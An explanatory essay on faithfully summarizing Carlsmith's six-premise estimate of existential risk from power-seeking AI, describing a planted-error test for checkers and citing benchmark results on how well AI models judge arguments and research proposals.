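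Each side has identified a real bias, and settling the dispute depends on how closely the steps are connected, not on how many premises there are. If one underlying fact, such as very rapid progress in AI, would make several premises true together, then credence in the later premises should be very high given that the earlier ones are true. Soares thinks people rarely raise it enough.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticizes the framing in a similar way. It argues that readers should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a dangerous system, which is harder than avoiding disaster from one particular system. Still, the review gives its own credences for Carlsmith's six premises and gets 30%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% comes from premise 3, at 75% instead of 40%, and premise 5, at 80% instead of 40%. Readers who saw only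 the two totals couldn't tell which premises account for the disagreement.

A faithful summary should therefore keep the six steps, even if the summarizer agrees with Soares. Rewriting the argument as a set of separate routes to disaster might improve it, but it would no longer be Carlsmith's argument. The summarizer can add, as their own note, that critics think dividing the risk this way makes it look too small.

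### Planting errors

To find out whether the check works, the checker needs a good summary to damage, such as this one:

> In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The first figure is the product of his rough probabilities for six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks (65%). There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Some deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage (65%). This will permanently disempower nearly everyone (40%), which will be an existential catastrophe (95%). He thought the true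 risk was slightly higher because a catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

Someone other than the checker then makes copies with one error in each:

| Planted error | What should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Delete premise 3 and its 40% | Multiplying gives 12.8% |
| Change premise 5 from 40% to 60% | Multiplying gives 7.7% |
| Delete premise 6 and its 95% | Only the list, since 5.4% is still "about 5%" |
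| Delete "each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true" | Only the list |
| Delete the last sentence | Only the list |
| Replace "rough guesses" with "calculations" | Comparing certainty |
| Replace "power-seeking AI" with "AI" | Comparing scope |
| Give "more than 10%" as the 2021 figure | Checking the version |

The checker receives the damaged copies mixed with undamaged ones and harmless paraphrases, without knowing which is which. As in the planted-error tests of automatic metrics, the results should show separately how many errors of each kind the checker found and how many good copies the checker rejected.

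A small test is weak evidence that a checker is reliable. A checker who finds ten dropped caveats out of ten may still miss about a quarter of them in the long run, because someone with a true detection rate of 74% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. It is better to use several different summaries, since a person who has seen the same one ten times will have memorized it.

### What an AI can do

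An AI can do much of the clerical work, and a calculator can do the multiplication. The AI can find earlier versions of the original, draft the list of premises and caveats, search the summary for words that express each item, and produce the damaged copies. It can also serve as an extra labeller. Models detect altered content more reliably than missing content, so the prompt should tell the AI to check the list one item at a time and quote the summary for every item it marks "kept".

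A person should approve the list, decide what the summary can leave out given its purpose, and settle the disputed labels. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and one weakness was picking out the key findings, which is similar to what step 2 requires.

Models judge arguments fairly well, but could do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into a score, where 0 is random guessing. The largest test compares models' ratings of objections with experts' ratings, on topics that include AI risk. Another checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 overall, and the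 researchers estimate the highest achievable score is about 91.

Models did much worse when they had to judge which research was worth doing. Baig and colleagues had them choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

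Checking a summary differs from choosing between proposals because the checker has an original to compare against. The two tasks are similar in step 3 and in the disputed labels, where the checker has to judge what matters and can't look up the answer. Before relying on a model for any of the labelling, the checker can test which kinds of error it finds in the damaged copies.
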